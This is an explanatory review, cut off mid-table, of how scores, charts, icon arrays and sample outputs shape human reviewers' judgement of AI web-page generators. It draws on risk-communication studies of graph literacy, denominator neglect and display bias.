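# Scores or examples: how the form of the evidence affects human judgement of AI outputs

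## What do reviewers see, and what would count as judging well?

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems ask people to review what the systems produce. A system can produce far more text, images or web pages than anyone has time to look at, so reviewers usually see only a score, a chart of scores, a few of the outputs, or some mixture of these. The form matters because people can draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether they see them as a percentage or a picture. Most experiments on this effect concern health risks and statistics. In a smaller number, people judged AI systems or their outputs.

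Suppose a company has to choose between two web-page generators, A and B. Each has built 400 pages on request, and paid raters have given every page a score from 1 to 10. For each generator, the company's reviewer gets the mean score (7.4 for A, 7.1 for B), a bar chart of how many pages earned each score, and twelve of the 400 pages chosen at random, shown in a browser as a visitor would see them.

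### Numbers, charts and examples

The mean is a numeric summary, one number that stands for 400 pages. A has the higher mean, but the bar charts also show how the scores are spread. A's scores form a single hump around 7 and 8, while B's form two humps, with 40 pages scoring 2 and the other 360 averaging about 7.7. So B usually does slightly better than A, but one time in ten it builds something the raters thought nearly worthless.

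The reviewer learns more from the chart than from the mean. But the chart restates the ten counts behind its bars, so a table of those counts would give the same information about the generators. The chart may make B's second hump easier to spot, though experiments would have to test this.

An example, meaning a single output shown as a user would see it, adds evidence that the scores don't contain. A reviewer who opens one of B's bad pages might find that the menu covers the text, which no plot of the scores could show. Or a page that the raters liked might have a contact form that sends nothing, in which case the score was measuring the wrong thing. But examples are weak evidence about frequency. Twelve random pages from B will include none of the bad ones about 28% of the time (0.9^12).

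An icon array is easy to confuse with a set of examples. It is a chart made of small symbols in a grid, one per person or case, with the affected ones marked. For generator B, it might be a hundred squares, one per page, with ten of them red. The reviewer can't tell from a red square what went wrong on that page, so the array is still a number in another form.

Numeric summaries often come with a standard error, which is roughly how far the mean of a batch of that size would typically fall from the true average. It equals the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, divided by the square root of the number of scores. B's scores have a standard deviation of about 2, so with 400 pages the standard error is 2/20, or 0.1. With 25 pages it would be 2/5, or 0.4, which is larger than the gap between the two generators. Adding pages shrinks the standard error but leaves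 the spread about the same. A reviewer who takes a small standard error to mean that B's pages are all much alike is therefore mistaken, because it means only that B's average is well known.

### Three review tasks

How useful each display is depends on the reviewer's task. Sometimes the task is to choose the best of several outputs. For example, a designer might ask B for five versions of a home page and keep one. B's average score over 400 other pages hardly matters here, because the designer can look at all five versions.

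Choosing between systems by looking at examples is harder. The company will never use the twelve pages in the sample, which only represent pages the generator has yet to build. The company needs to know how often each generator does well or badly, and 400 scores are a much better guide to that than twelve pages, provided the scores measure something the company cares about.

Reviewers may also need to find rare failures. Suppose one page in 400 displays a customer's home address. The mean score is almost useless for finding it, because a page that drops from 10 to 1 lowers the average of 400 pages by only about 0.02. A count of such failures would work very well, but only if somebody had thought to count them. A random sample of twelve pages will miss a one-in-400 failure about 97% of the time. Someone has to look at the right page, and it is difficult to get that page in front of them.

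### Graphicacy, graph literacy and numeracy

Restating a number helps only readers who can understand the new form. The general name for this ability is graphicacy. *Graphicacy Should Be the Fourth Ace in the Pack* (Balchin and Coleman, 1966) defines it as the intellectual skill needed to communicate relationships that words or mathematical notation alone cannot convey. *Articulacy* (2025), a post on the geography teaching blog Living Geography, lists the article as first appearing in *The Times Educational Supplement* in November 1965. Balchin and Coleman were geographers, and Brazil's *Graphicacy and Art Education* traces the idea to a need they recognised in their own subject. They wanted schools to teach graphicacy early, as a complement to literacy and numeracy.

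Their notion of graphicacy covered making pictures as well as reading them, and it included maps and photographs along with charts. By that definition, looking critically at a rendered web page also takes graphicacy. Later researchers on health risks mostly measured something narrower, graph literacy, which is the ability to read data from graphs and draw inferences from them.

The standard test is the thirteen-question Graph Literacy Scale, which Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011), in *Graph Literacy*, tried out on nationally representative samples of about 500 people each in Germany and the United States. Its questions fall into three levels, and Soler Wenglein, Heidenreich and Friederichs (2025), in *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students*, describe questions from each:

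- *Reading the data* means finding a value that is there in the graph. A pie chart of cancer deaths has a slice for lung cancer that fills a quarter of the circle, and the reader has to give the percentage.
- *Reading between the data* means relating values to each other, as when the reader adds up the slices for three diseases in the same pie.
- *Reading beyond the data* means inferring something that the graph does not directly show, such as where a line will go next, or whether the graph supports a conclusion at all.

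Germans and Americans both got a little over nine of the thirteen questions right on average, and about a third of each population had both low graph literacy and low numeracy. The 449 medical students whom Soler Wenglein and colleagues tested at Münster did much better, averaging 11.4. But one question was hard even for them. They saw two line charts side by side, both showing the percentage of sick patients on a vertical axis with no scale, and had to say which treatment reduced that percentage more. One line seemed to fall further, but without scales the right answer was "can't say", which only 48.3% of the students gave.

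That question is the closest to an AI review. Suppose a bar chart shows the mean scores of the two web-page generators, 7.4 for A and 7.1 for B, on an axis that starts at 7.0. A's bar would be four times as tall as B's. A reviewer who only reads the data would get both means right, but would need the higher levels to notice that the bar heights exaggerate a difference of 0.3.

Numeracy is the equivalent skill with numbers, especially probabilities. *Approximate Number Processing Skills Contribute to Decision Making Under Objective Risk* describes the usual test questions: which is the bigger risk, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, or how much more likely a die is to land on 1 or 6 than on 3 (twice as likely). People can be good at one skill and poor at the other, so the best display depends partly on the reader.

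### What counts as judging well

An experiment that compares displays needs a measure of good judgement. The clearest measure is whether people choose correctly, which requires one option to be better in every respect that matters. Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011) set up such a choice in *Cool but Counterproductive*. They asked more than 3,000 American internet users to imagine a diagnosis of thyroid cancer and choose between two equally effective radiation treatments. In one version, beam therapy caused fatigue in 12% of patients and mouth or throat problems in 21%, compared with 11% and 15% for seed therapy. Seed therapy was therefore the better choice for anyone who wanted fewer side effects. All participants saw the percentages, and 73.8% of those who also saw finished icon arrays chose seed therapy, compared with only 61.6% of those who had to fill in the arrays themselves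 with a mouse.

A correct choice can be partly luck. In the group with finished arrays, 63.7% could say which treatment had the higher rate of mouth and throat problems, fewer than had chosen the better treatment, so some must have chosen correctly without knowing one of the two reasons it was better. Experimenters therefore also test what people have understood, usually separating gist from verbatim knowledge.

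Gist knowledge is knowing which quantity is larger or better, while verbatim knowledge is knowing the figures. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 Spanish students information about three painkillers and tested both kinds of knowledge. For example, they asked which painkiller was worst overall (gist) and how many patients have side effects with ibuprofen (verbatim). Among students who were randomly assigned a display, the share of correct verbatim answers fell from 76% with the sheet in front of them to 48% from memory two hours later, while the share of correct gist answers fell from 86% to 74%. A reviewer who reads a report in the morning and votes in the afternoon is therefore probably relying on gist knowledge.

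Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) divide comprehension more finely in a systematic review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*. They distinguish between finding a number on the page, remembering it later, picking the largest or smallest of several, placing a number in a category such as "elevated", and calculating with it. Picking the largest is close to gist, while finding, remembering and calculating are closer to verbatim knowledge.

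An estimate is calibrated if it matches the true frequency. If one in ten of B's pages is bad, a reviewer who guesses one in fifty because the twelve pages they saw happened to look fine is poorly calibrated. Judgements about single outputs can also be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the pages to which a reviewer gives an 80% chance of working should work. But calibration is not enough, because a reviewer can be perfectly calibrated by giving every page from B a 90% chance of being good, without knowing which pages are bad.

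All these measures assume a right answer to check against, but often no single answer is right for everybody. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also ran a version in which beam therapy caused less mouth and throat trouble (13% against 15%) but slightly more fatigue (12% against 11%), so the better treatment depended on how much a patient minded each side effect. With the web-page generators, a clinic that publishes pages unchecked should probably take A, because it can't tolerate one broken page in ten, while a design studio that throws away bad drafts anyway might do better with B. Both can be good decisions, so cases like these should be judged by decision quality, meaning how well the choice serves the decision-maker's own aims, given the evidence at hand. One way to quantify this is expected loss, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available, by the decision-maker's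 own reckoning. Decision quality matters most to a reviewer, but it is the hardest measure to use in an experiment because the experimenter has to know what each person wants.

These measures exclude confidence and preference for a display. Preference between outputs is different, because it is often the judgement a reviewer has to make. People can like a display for reasons unrelated to what they learn from it. When Gaissmaier and colleagues let half their students choose between numbers and graphs, the students who could choose found their display more attractive, and those who chose graphs also rated the information as more accessible. Their verbatim knowledge was slightly better than under random assignment, but their gist and overall knowledge were not.

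Confidence has a similar defect. A reviewer who has seen twelve good pages may feel sure of a generator that fails one time in ten, and the feeling alone doesn't show whether it is justified. An experimenter can test calibration by comparing reviewers' confidence with how often they are right, but reviewers score well on that test when the two match, not simply by being more confident.

### Why risk communication is the place to look

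Researchers in risk communication have spent decades studying how to convey probabilities, mostly medical ones, to people who have to act on them. Their problem resembles the reviewer's, but their experiments have two features that reviews of AI outputs usually lack. First, the experimenters change the display and keep the quantity the same, so a difference in judgement must come from the display. Second, they know the right answer, because a 12% risk is 12% whether it appears as a numeral or as twelve red squares in a grid of 100.

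The largest collection of this work is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review that found 316 eligible articles on communicating probabilities. It included only studies that gave lay people the same health figures in two or more formats and measured the result (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*). Even small changes of format can matter. People tend to think a risk is larger when they read "1 in 100" than when they read "1%", and they find it harder to tell which of two risks is greater when both are written as "1 in X".

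The project found no format that was best for every purpose. For instance, describing a risk factor's effect in relative terms ("twice as likely") has more influence on what people intend to do than giving the risk before and after, but people calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities. The best display therefore depends on which of the measures above one wants to improve.

The 316 articles also provide limited evidence. Ancker and colleagues examined 218 findings on how well people find, remember, compare, categorise and calculate with single probabilities. They rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient, largely because the studies differed too much in design to combine. The project excluded studies of professional audiences, so it tells us little about how well an expert reviewer would do.

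## Do graphs give people a better grasp of a risk than numbers?

Graphs sometimes give people a better grasp of a risk, mainly when people have to calculate something and can see the numbers as well as the graph. Experiments conflict on whether graphs help when people only have to read or remember a risk. Graphs more reliably change how large a risk seems, which isn't the same as helping people understand it. They can make the risk seem larger or smaller, depending on whether they include the people who were not harmed.

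Most of the evidence comes from the Making Numbers Meaningful review. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) report that the review's 316 articles yielded 1,119 findings. Each finding compares two formats on one measure, so one experiment can produce many. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give the example of an experiment that compares percentages, icon arrays and bar charts on three measures: recall, the ability to spot the best treatment, and the choice of treatment. Three comparisons on each measure give nine findings. All nine come from the same participants, so they are not independent evidence.

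### How the review sorts and grades its findings

The reviewers grouped the findings by the reader's task. In a point task, the reader looks for a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. In a difference task, the reader compares probabilities, for example to see how much a drug lowers the chance of a relapse. In a synthesis task, the reader combines several probabilities into one judgement, as a patient does when weighing a drug's benefits against its harms. Another group covers trends over time.

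Pairs of reviewers then scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, based on factors such as sample size and the quality of the measures. Evidence counts as strong if at least two credible findings agree almost completely and at least one of them scores 7 or higher. It is moderate if all the findings have middling credibility, or if some show an effect and others show none. A single highly credible finding counts as weak evidence. If significant effects point in opposite directions, the reviewers call the evidence insufficient, however many findings there are.

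In this scheme, "strong" describes agreement between findings, not the size of an effect. Two experiments can be enough, and the reviewers also use the term when experiments agree that a format makes no difference.

### Reading, comparing and calculating

Feldman-Stewart and colleagues (2000), in *Perception of Quantitative Information for Treatment Decisions*, made an early attempt to separate the tasks people use probabilities for. They found that numbers worked best when people had to estimate the difference between two chances. Simple graphics such as vertical bars worked well when people only had to judge which chance was larger.

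A later experiment by Hawley and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues include in their review of point tasks, fits this division. People answered questions about the number of patients affected better from a table than from icon arrays, bar charts or pie charts, but the table was worse for identifying differences between the numbers.

Other results are harder to reconcile. Tait and colleagues ran two similar experiments on how well parents understood the risks and benefits of medical research. In one, parents understood more from icon arrays than from a table or plain text, but in the other they understood more from the table than from the icon arrays. Ancker and colleagues collected eleven broadly similar findings on how well people identified or recalled a probability from numbers or from graphics, and could not say which was better. Eight findings that compared one type of graph with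 another conflicted just as much.

The evidence on calculation is clearer. If 75% of untreated patients recover and 90% of those who take a drug do, readers calculate the difference more accurately when they see both these figures and a pair of icon arrays than when they see only one of the two. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, rate this evidence as strong. However, it consists of three findings from one research team, and the benefit may be largest among people with high graph literacy, or even limited to them. Benda and colleagues also advise designers to avoid making readers calculate where possible. If a report states that "15 percentage points more patients recover", readers no longer need to do the calculation, which is the only task that graphs clearly help with.

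People seem to understand a risk about equally well from icons or bars. Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that people calculate differences about equally well from either, as long as both kinds of graph show the whole group. In a randomised trial with 407 participants, Scalia and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding (*Comparing the Impact of an Icon Array versus a Bar Graph on Preference and Understanding of Risk Information*, 2021). A trial of that size could miss a small difference but would probably have detected a large one.

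The table below adds the grades from two companion articles on how people react to a format. These are *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) and *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025). A part-to-whole graphic shows both the affected and the unaffected cases, as a normal icon array does, while a numerator-only graphic shows only the affected cases.

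| Change of format | Reading one probability | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Part-to-whole icon array instead of numbers | Risk seems smaller (strong) | Stronger intention to act (moderate) |
| Part-to-whole icon array added to numbers | Risk seems the same size (strong); effect on recall unclear (conflicting) | Difference seems the same size (moderate); calculation easier (strong) |
| Numerator-only icon array instead of numbers | Risk seems larger (strong) | Difference seems larger (moderate); stronger intention to act (strong) |
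| Numerator-only graphic instead of part-to-whole | Risk seems larger (strong) | Difference seems larger (strong); stronger intention to act (strong) |
| Bar chart instead of numbers | Effect on size of risk unclear (conflicting) | No change in intention to act (moderate) |
| Bar chart instead of icon array | Risk seems larger (moderate) | Calculation about equally accurate (weak) |
| "1 in X" instead of a rate per 100 | Risk seems larger (strong) | Calculation harder (strong) |
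| "Halves the risk" instead of the two probabilities | Not applicable | Difference seems larger (strong); stronger intention to act (strong) |

Some of these grades look generous. The claim that a risk seems smaller in an icon array than in numbers rests on twelve findings. In seven, people who saw the array thought the risk was smaller or worried less about it. The other five showed no difference. Under the reviewers' own rules, that split should probably count as moderate.

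Most of the strong grades in the table also concern how large something seems or what people intend to do about it, because researchers have studied these reactions more than comprehension. The two articles on comprehension, one for single probabilities and one for differences, have 271 findings between them. The two companion articles have about 670, nearly all on perceptions, feelings, intentions, trust or liking for a format. So the review is a better guide to how a graph will sway people than to what they will learn from it.

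### How an icon array counters denominator neglect

Denominator neglect means paying attention to the number of cases affected while ignoring the total number of cases. It causes the most trouble when the groups differ in size. Suppose a company tests two more web-page generators, C and D, and finds that forms lose visitors' data on 5 of 100 pages from C and on 15 of 800 pages from D. C fails on 5% of its pages and D on just under 1.9%, so C's failure rate is more than two and a half times D's. But a reviewer who compares only 5 with 15 will think D is three times as bad.

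An icon array can correct the mistake in the following way:

1. The designer draws one square per page, all the same size. C gets a block of 100 squares and D gets eight such blocks.
2. The designer colours the failures red, five in C's block and fifteen across D's eight. The other 785 of D's squares stay white. The phrase "15 of 800" left the reviewer to imagine those pages, and now they take up most of the display.
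3. The reviewer can compare how thickly the red squares are spread. C has five in its one block, while D has fewer than two per block on average. This is a comparison of rates, although the reviewer hasn't divided anything.

A designer can get the same result without a graph by giving both rates the same denominator. C's rate is equivalent to 40 failures in 800 pages, and nobody is likely to think that is better than 15 in 800.

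*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes work by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic on this kind of neglect in representative samples of Americans and Germans. Participants judged how well a treatment worked from groups of treated and untreated patients that differed in size, and the researchers examined how errors varied with numeracy.

The mechanism suggests that icon arrays should correct the neglect, but the evidence is less certain. Benda and colleagues identified three relevant findings and judged them to conflict. In one, adding pairs of icon arrays to rates with different denominators reduced the neglect, especially among people reading in a foreign language. In another, people worried less about rare side effects when the rates were out of 100 than when they were out of 1,000, and icon arrays did not remove this effect. In the third, the size of the denominator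 had no effect on worry, so there was no neglect for an array to correct.

But the last two experiments changed the denominator of the whole display from 100 to 1,000, while the first asked people to compare rates with different denominators, as the reviewer of C and D has to do. So the only direct evidence on unequal groups favours the icon array, and it is one finding of middling credibility. A shared denominator is the safer remedy. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues judge that there is strong evidence it helps people calculate, and the designer only has to do one multiplication.

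### Displays that leave out the denominator

A display showing only the numerators of C and D would place five red squares next to fifteen. It would be accurate, but it would make denominator neglect almost unavoidable.

Leaving out the unaffected cases matters even when the groups are the same size. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100. A numerator-only display shows a row of ten figures above a row of five, which makes it easy to see that the drug halves the risk. A part-to-whole display shows two grids of 100 figures, one with ten coloured and the other with five. The grids look similar because both are mostly white, and it is easy to see that the drug spares five people in a hundred. Both displays are accurate, but the numerator-only one emphasises the relative reduction, as the phrase "halves the risk" does. The review found that this phrase also makes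 a treatment seem more effective.

Early experiments on graphs and risk-taking used numerator-only displays, which show the number of people harmed but not the total at risk. Stone, Yates and Parker (1997), in *Effects of Numerical and Graphical Displays on Professed Risk-Taking Behavior*, asked people how much they would pay for safer versions of products. According to Benda and colleagues, people offered more when icons represented those harmed than when they saw the same risks as numbers. In the second experiment, a pair of bars had much the same effect as the icons, so the effect did not depend on drawing people. Schirillo and Stone found the same advantage for icons over numbers in two further experiments.

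In later experiments by Stone and colleagues, people thought the safer product made less of a difference when they saw pie charts, or bars that showed the whole group, than when they saw plain rates. So for these rare harms, numerator-only graphics made the improvement look largest, part-to-whole graphics made it look smallest, and numbers came in between. This pattern counts against the explanation that graphics affect people by making risks vivid, because both kinds of graphic should then have made the improvement look larger than numbers did. A better explanation is that numerator-only graphics leave out the people who weren't harmed, though the evidence that part-to-whole graphics make a difference seem smaller than numbers do is weak.

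Printing the denominator beside the icons doesn't seem to help much. In one highly credible experiment, Stone and colleagues put it in bold red type next to a numerator-only array, and people's impression of the difference in risk stayed the same. Bar charts can have the same problem. Okan and colleagues found that people had a stronger intention to act after seeing bar charts with a shortened vertical axis than after seeing charts with the full scale. A chart of failure rates whose axis stops at 10% therefore works much like a numerator-only array.

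The evidence is more consistent for differences between risks than for single risks. Benda and colleagues' findings on how large a difference seems all point in the same direction. Of the ten findings Ancker and colleagues report on perceptions and feelings about a single probability, about half showed no difference between numerator-only and part-to-whole graphics. This may be because readers who see two rows of icons tend to form a ratio between them, which they can't do with a single row.

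Numerator-only displays can increase people's concern about a risk while reducing their understanding of it. There is weak evidence that people calculate differences less accurately from these displays than from part-to-whole graphics, and remember single probabilities less well. Two findings by Stone and colleagues suggest that people answer questions about a rate less accurately when it is shown with numerator-only icons than when it is shown alone.

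### What the guidelines recommend

The International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration issues guidance for leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. Its 2021 papers on presenting probabilities contain 35 recommendations. In one of these papers, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues), nine risk communication experts from five countries reviewed how to present numerical probabilities. The literature had grown so large that the collaboration settled for a narrative review of selected topics. The Making Numbers Meaningful team then checked all 35 recommendations against its own, more exhaustive collection of research.

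Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found no evidence that contradicted any of the recommendations. They found strong support for using part-to-whole graphics and consistent denominators, and for avoiding "1 in X" formats, relative risks, and words such as "unlikely" in place of numbers. They found less evidence for labels that tell readers whether a number is good or bad, and for advice about putting an estimate in context. Both groups wanted more research on interactive displays and on how to communicate uncertainty, and agreed that no single format is best for every situation. An earlier systematic review, *Evidence based risk communication* (Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating, 2014), similarly concluded that visual aids can improve patients' understanding, but that the studies were too varied to establish any one method as superior.

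This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because Zikmund-Fisher co-wrote both the Bonner paper and the later review, and the two projects drew on much of the same research. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also describe a narrower benefit of part-to-whole graphics than better understanding. They say these graphics keep the format from amplifying people's impression of a risk or of a treatment's effect. That is a good reason to prefer a full icon array to a row of red figures, but a much weaker reason to replace a clear percentage with an icon array.

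### Better understanding or a different feeling?

If a display makes people less worried about a rare side effect, they may have understood how rare it is, or the display may make every risk look smaller. A study that tests only one risk can't distinguish between these explanations. If people understand the risks better, they should respond more to large risks and less to small ones, whereas a general shift in feeling would move both responses in the same direction.

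*Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* reports experiments that added icon arrays to an American health agency's announcement about side effects of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. People tended to become more averse to the vaccine without the icon array, but not when they saw the very small risk displayed in one. That may well be the right reaction to such a small risk. But the result is about attitudes, and it doesn't show whether the same display would leave people properly worried about a dangerous vaccine.

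Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, ran experiments that can distinguish the two explanations. Californian psychology students played a computer game in which they could try to defuse a bomb or pass. They gained 10 points if they succeeded and lost 10 or more if the bomb exploded. The chance of an explosion ranged from 5% to 25%, and students saw it either as a percentage or as an icon array.

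The size of the loss determined whether a risk was worth taking. With a 90% chance of winning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, for example, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or a gain of 5 points. If the loss is 140 points, the average result is a loss of 5. Each student made 75 decisions. Taking the risk gained an average of 5 points in 25 of them, broke even in 25 and lost 5 in the other 25. A perfect player would take all the good bets and none of the bad ones, for an expected total of 125 points.

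The students fell far short of that with every display. In the first experiment, with 88 students, their choices had an expected value of about 21 points with percentages and 23 with icon arrays. The second experiment, with 113 students, compared percentages with two kinds of icon array, one with the red icons in a block at the bottom and one with them scattered across the grid. The expected totals were 26 points for percentages, 23 for grouped icons and 31 for scattered icons, but the differences were not statistically significant.

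In the second experiment, students who saw scattered icons did take fewer risks than the other two groups, especially when an explosion was more likely. But in this game, a bet with a 25% chance of an explosion was no worse than one with a 5% chance, because the losses were correspondingly smaller. The icons also did not make students significantly better overall at telling good bets from bad ones.

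In a third experiment, Price and colleagues asked people what percentages the arrays represented, and the answers supported the simple explanation that scattered icons look more numerous. By contrast, in the Making Numbers Meaningful review, whose search ended in 2020, Ancker and colleagues had found moderate evidence, from eight findings, that scattering or grouping the icons makes no difference to how large a risk seems. The two results may differ because the students made dozens of quick decisions, while most people in health experiments look at one or two risks.

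People's memory of a risk can also improve without changing their impression of its size. There is strong evidence that people remember a probability better from an icon array of human figures than from one of blocks, and strong evidence that the shape of the icons doesn't affect how large the risk seems. Each conclusion rests on only two or three findings, but together they show why an experimenter who measures only worry, or only recall, can miss a display's effect.

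For single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence that only three formats change what people do or intend to do: the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and framing, which means describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. None of these is a graph. More formats make a difference when people compare probabilities, including two kinds of icon array, but most of this evidence concerns intentions, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire on the same day. Adarkwah and colleagues are among the few who looked at actual behaviour. They checked after three months whether people had kept to a lifestyle change or taken their medication, and found that the type of graph had made no difference.

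## Who is helped by graphs, and do people pick the display they understand best?

Graphs seem to help people who read them well and hinder people who don't. An experiment that compares only average scores can miss this, because if a graph raises half the group's scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten, the average stays the same. This may explain some of the conflicting results on how well people read and remember risks. When people can choose between a graph and numbers, they don't reliably choose the one they would understand better.

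### Strong and weak graph readers

Gaissmaier, Wegwarth and colleagues (2012), in *Numbers Can Be Worth a Thousand Pictures*, looked for such differences among 275 people from a research institute's participant pool in Berlin. Each person got a printed sheet about either painkillers or smoking. The painkiller sheet gave the number of patients who got relief or side effects from three drugs and a placebo. The smoking sheet gave the number of smokers, former smokers and nonsmokers in every 100 who would die of various diseases within ten years.

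Two of the 14 versions of the sheets gave plain figures such as "4 out of 10", and the other 12 showed the same figures as graphics, at four levels of realism. The least realistic graphics looked like bars or pies divided into units, and the most realistic were icon arrays with photographs. Readers could work out the exact figures from any of the graphics by counting.

Participants answered gist and verbatim questions with the sheet in front of them, then from memory after about half an hour, and again by e-mail after two weeks, when 215 replied. The average gist score fell from 83% to 76% to 70%, and the average verbatim score fell from 54% to 35% to 23%.

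Using photographs instead of abstract units made no difference to how much people learned or remembered. The researchers also gave everyone the thirteen-question Graph Literacy Scale and divided them at the median score. High scorers knew more when they had graphics than when they had plain numbers, and low scorers knew more when they had numbers.

The statistical evidence for this interaction is modest (F(4, 185) = 2.60, p = .04, partial eta squared = .05). The interaction accounted for about 5% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left over. It disappeared when the researchers removed the people who had seen plain numbers (p = .74), so it depended entirely on the comparison with that group. The degrees of freedom imply that only 30 people in the group finished all three tests. Among them, the weaker graph readers outscored the stronger ones (p = .07). It's hard to see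 why being good at graphs would make someone worse at reading "4 out of 10", so chance may have exaggerated the pattern.

The median split is another limitation. The researchers used it because most people scored near the top of the scale, leaving too few at each score to analyse separately. But it treats everyone in the same half as equally skilled, and "low" only means low compared with the other participants. The low group got 75% of the graph literacy questions right, slightly more than the German average of 72%. About 70% of the participants had a college degree. So the experiment included few people who were really bad at reading graphs.

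A later experiment supports the main result. Gaissmaier and colleagues used the same painkiller data with the 160 Spanish students in *The Lure of Beauty*, analysed graph literacy as a continuous score and found a much clearer interaction (p < .001). Averaged over the immediate test and the one two hours later, students with low graph literacy scored 76% with numbers and 67% with graphs. Those with high graph literacy scored 70% with numbers and 77% with graphs, but this difference wasn't significant after adjustment for other factors (p = .18). The harm to weak graph readers is therefore better established than the benefit to strong ones.

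The harm may also be small. Durand, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph literacy matters*, surveyed 436 Americans on Medicaid, public health insurance mainly for people with low incomes. Their graph literacy was much lower than that of earlier American samples. Each person answered three questions about cancer risks from a table, three from a bar graph and three from an icon array. On average, they got 1.91 right with the table, 1.85 with the bars and 1.80 with the icons. Tables did best, as the Berlin result suggests, but by about a tenth of a question at most.

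### The effort of reading icons

Even when people can understand a graph, it may take them more work than numbers do. Earlier experiments had found that people spend longer on graphs, but this could be because they find graphs more engaging. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* (Tiede and Gaissmaier, 2023) separated the two explanations by giving some people a time limit. If people spend longer on graphs only because they find them engaging, a time limit shouldn't hurt their understanding of graphs more than their understanding of numbers.

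The 665 participants, all US residents, imagined that they had multiple sclerosis and chose one of six invented drugs. The drugs came in two sets of three, each with one drug that was clearly best. In one set, for example, the best drug helped 67 in 100 patients and gave 31 side effects, while the other two helped no more patients and gave more of them side effects. Choosing the best drug in either set counted as correct. Participants also answered eight questions about the figures, which stayed on the screen. Those under time pressure had 30 seconds to choose a drug and 15 or 25 seconds to answer each question.

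Without a time limit, people took longer with icon arrays than with numbers, and their knowledge scores were 9 percentage points lower. Time pressure lowered their scores by 15 points more with icons than with numbers, so they do seem to need the extra time. But they chose the right drug about equally often with either format, and time pressure didn't hurt their choices significantly more with icons.

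Icon arrays seem to have done worse here than in many earlier studies, perhaps because participants saw twelve on one page, two for each of six drugs. Tiede and Gaissmaier point out that most earlier studies showed people only one array, and that several studies using more than one also found no advantage over numbers. A reviewer comparing six AI systems is in a similar position to these participants.

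In this experiment, unlike the two with painkillers, the better format did not appear to depend on graph literacy. This is weak evidence against such a dependence, though, because the researchers measured graph literacy with only four questions, and people's answers were not very consistent across them (Cronbach's alpha was 0.33).

### Mixed formats and misleading shapes

Some participants saw three of the drugs as numbers and the other three as icon arrays. The figures never contradicted each other, but these participants chose worse than those who saw all six drugs in one format. Without a time limit, the odds of choosing correctly were about five times as high with all numbers, and four times as high with all icons, as with the mix.

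People also tended to choose drugs shown as icons. Tiede and Gaissmaier estimate a 65% chance of choosing one of these, although each drug was equally likely to appear in either format. In their model, this figure applies to people of average skill who had chosen one of the four inferior drugs, so it doesn't measure the bias among those who chose well.

Another group saw the same mixture but first had to type the number that each icon array represented. They got 91% of these numbers right on average, and then chose about as accurately as people who saw only numbers or only icons. So people can usually translate icons into numbers, but they don't seem to do it unless asked. If a reviewer gets one developer's results in a chart and a rival's in a table, it would probably help to write both sets of figures in one list before comparing them.

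The shape of a graph sometimes conflicts with its numbers or labels. Suppose a chart shows the share of pages *without* errors from several generators, and a reviewer has to find the generator with the most errors. The right answer is the shortest bar, but the tallest is tempting. In *How People with Low and High Graph Literacy Process Health Graphs*, Okan, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2016) tested people on medical graphs with this kind of conflict, including some with upside-down scales, and recorded their eye movements.

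In the larger of the two experiments, 51 people saw graphs whose shape conflicted with their labels or scales. They answered correctly 42% of the time and followed the misleading shape 55% of the time. When the conflict was in the vertical scale, strong graph readers followed the shape less often than weak ones (55% versus 70%). The strong readers also spent longer looking at the labels or scales that held the answer, but they still missed most of the conflicts in scales. Everyone first saw 16 ordinary graphs whose shape could be trusted, which may have made these errors more likely.

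### A bias that grows with skill

Paying attention to the scale can also mislead a reader. Suppose a bar rises from the bottom of a chart to 7, the mean score of a generator's pages. Scores of 5 and 9 are both two points from the mean, and the bar doesn't show which is more common. But people tend to think that values inside the bar, such as 5, are more likely than equally distant values outside it, such as 9. Psychologists call this the within-the-bar bias.

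*Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how bar graphs bias health decisions. In the first, 458 Spanish students imagined that their blood glucose had started the week at an ideal level and had since varied by up to 20% in either direction, with an average change of zero, so they had no good reason to want it higher or lower. Students tended to want a treatment that would raise their glucose if they saw the average as a bar rising from the bottom of the chart, and one that would lower it if the bar hung from the top. Strong and weak graph readers showed about the same bias.

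The researchers suspected that weaker graph readers had ignored the graph and relied on the accompanying text. In the second experiment, with 818 Americans, they made everyone who got a graph look at it by itself for at least ten seconds. This time, people with higher graph literacy showed slightly more bias, both in the treatment they wanted and in the glucose readings they thought likely.

The third experiment used a chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing how much added sugar Americans eat. Women aged 20 to 39 averaged 275 kilocalories a day. The 611 participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely a woman of that age was to have eaten about 125 kilocalories on a given day, and how likely she was to have eaten about 425. Some saw the original bars, some dots in place of the bars, and some a table.

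| Display | Rating for 125 kcal (below the mean) | Rating for 425 kcal (above the mean) | Gap |
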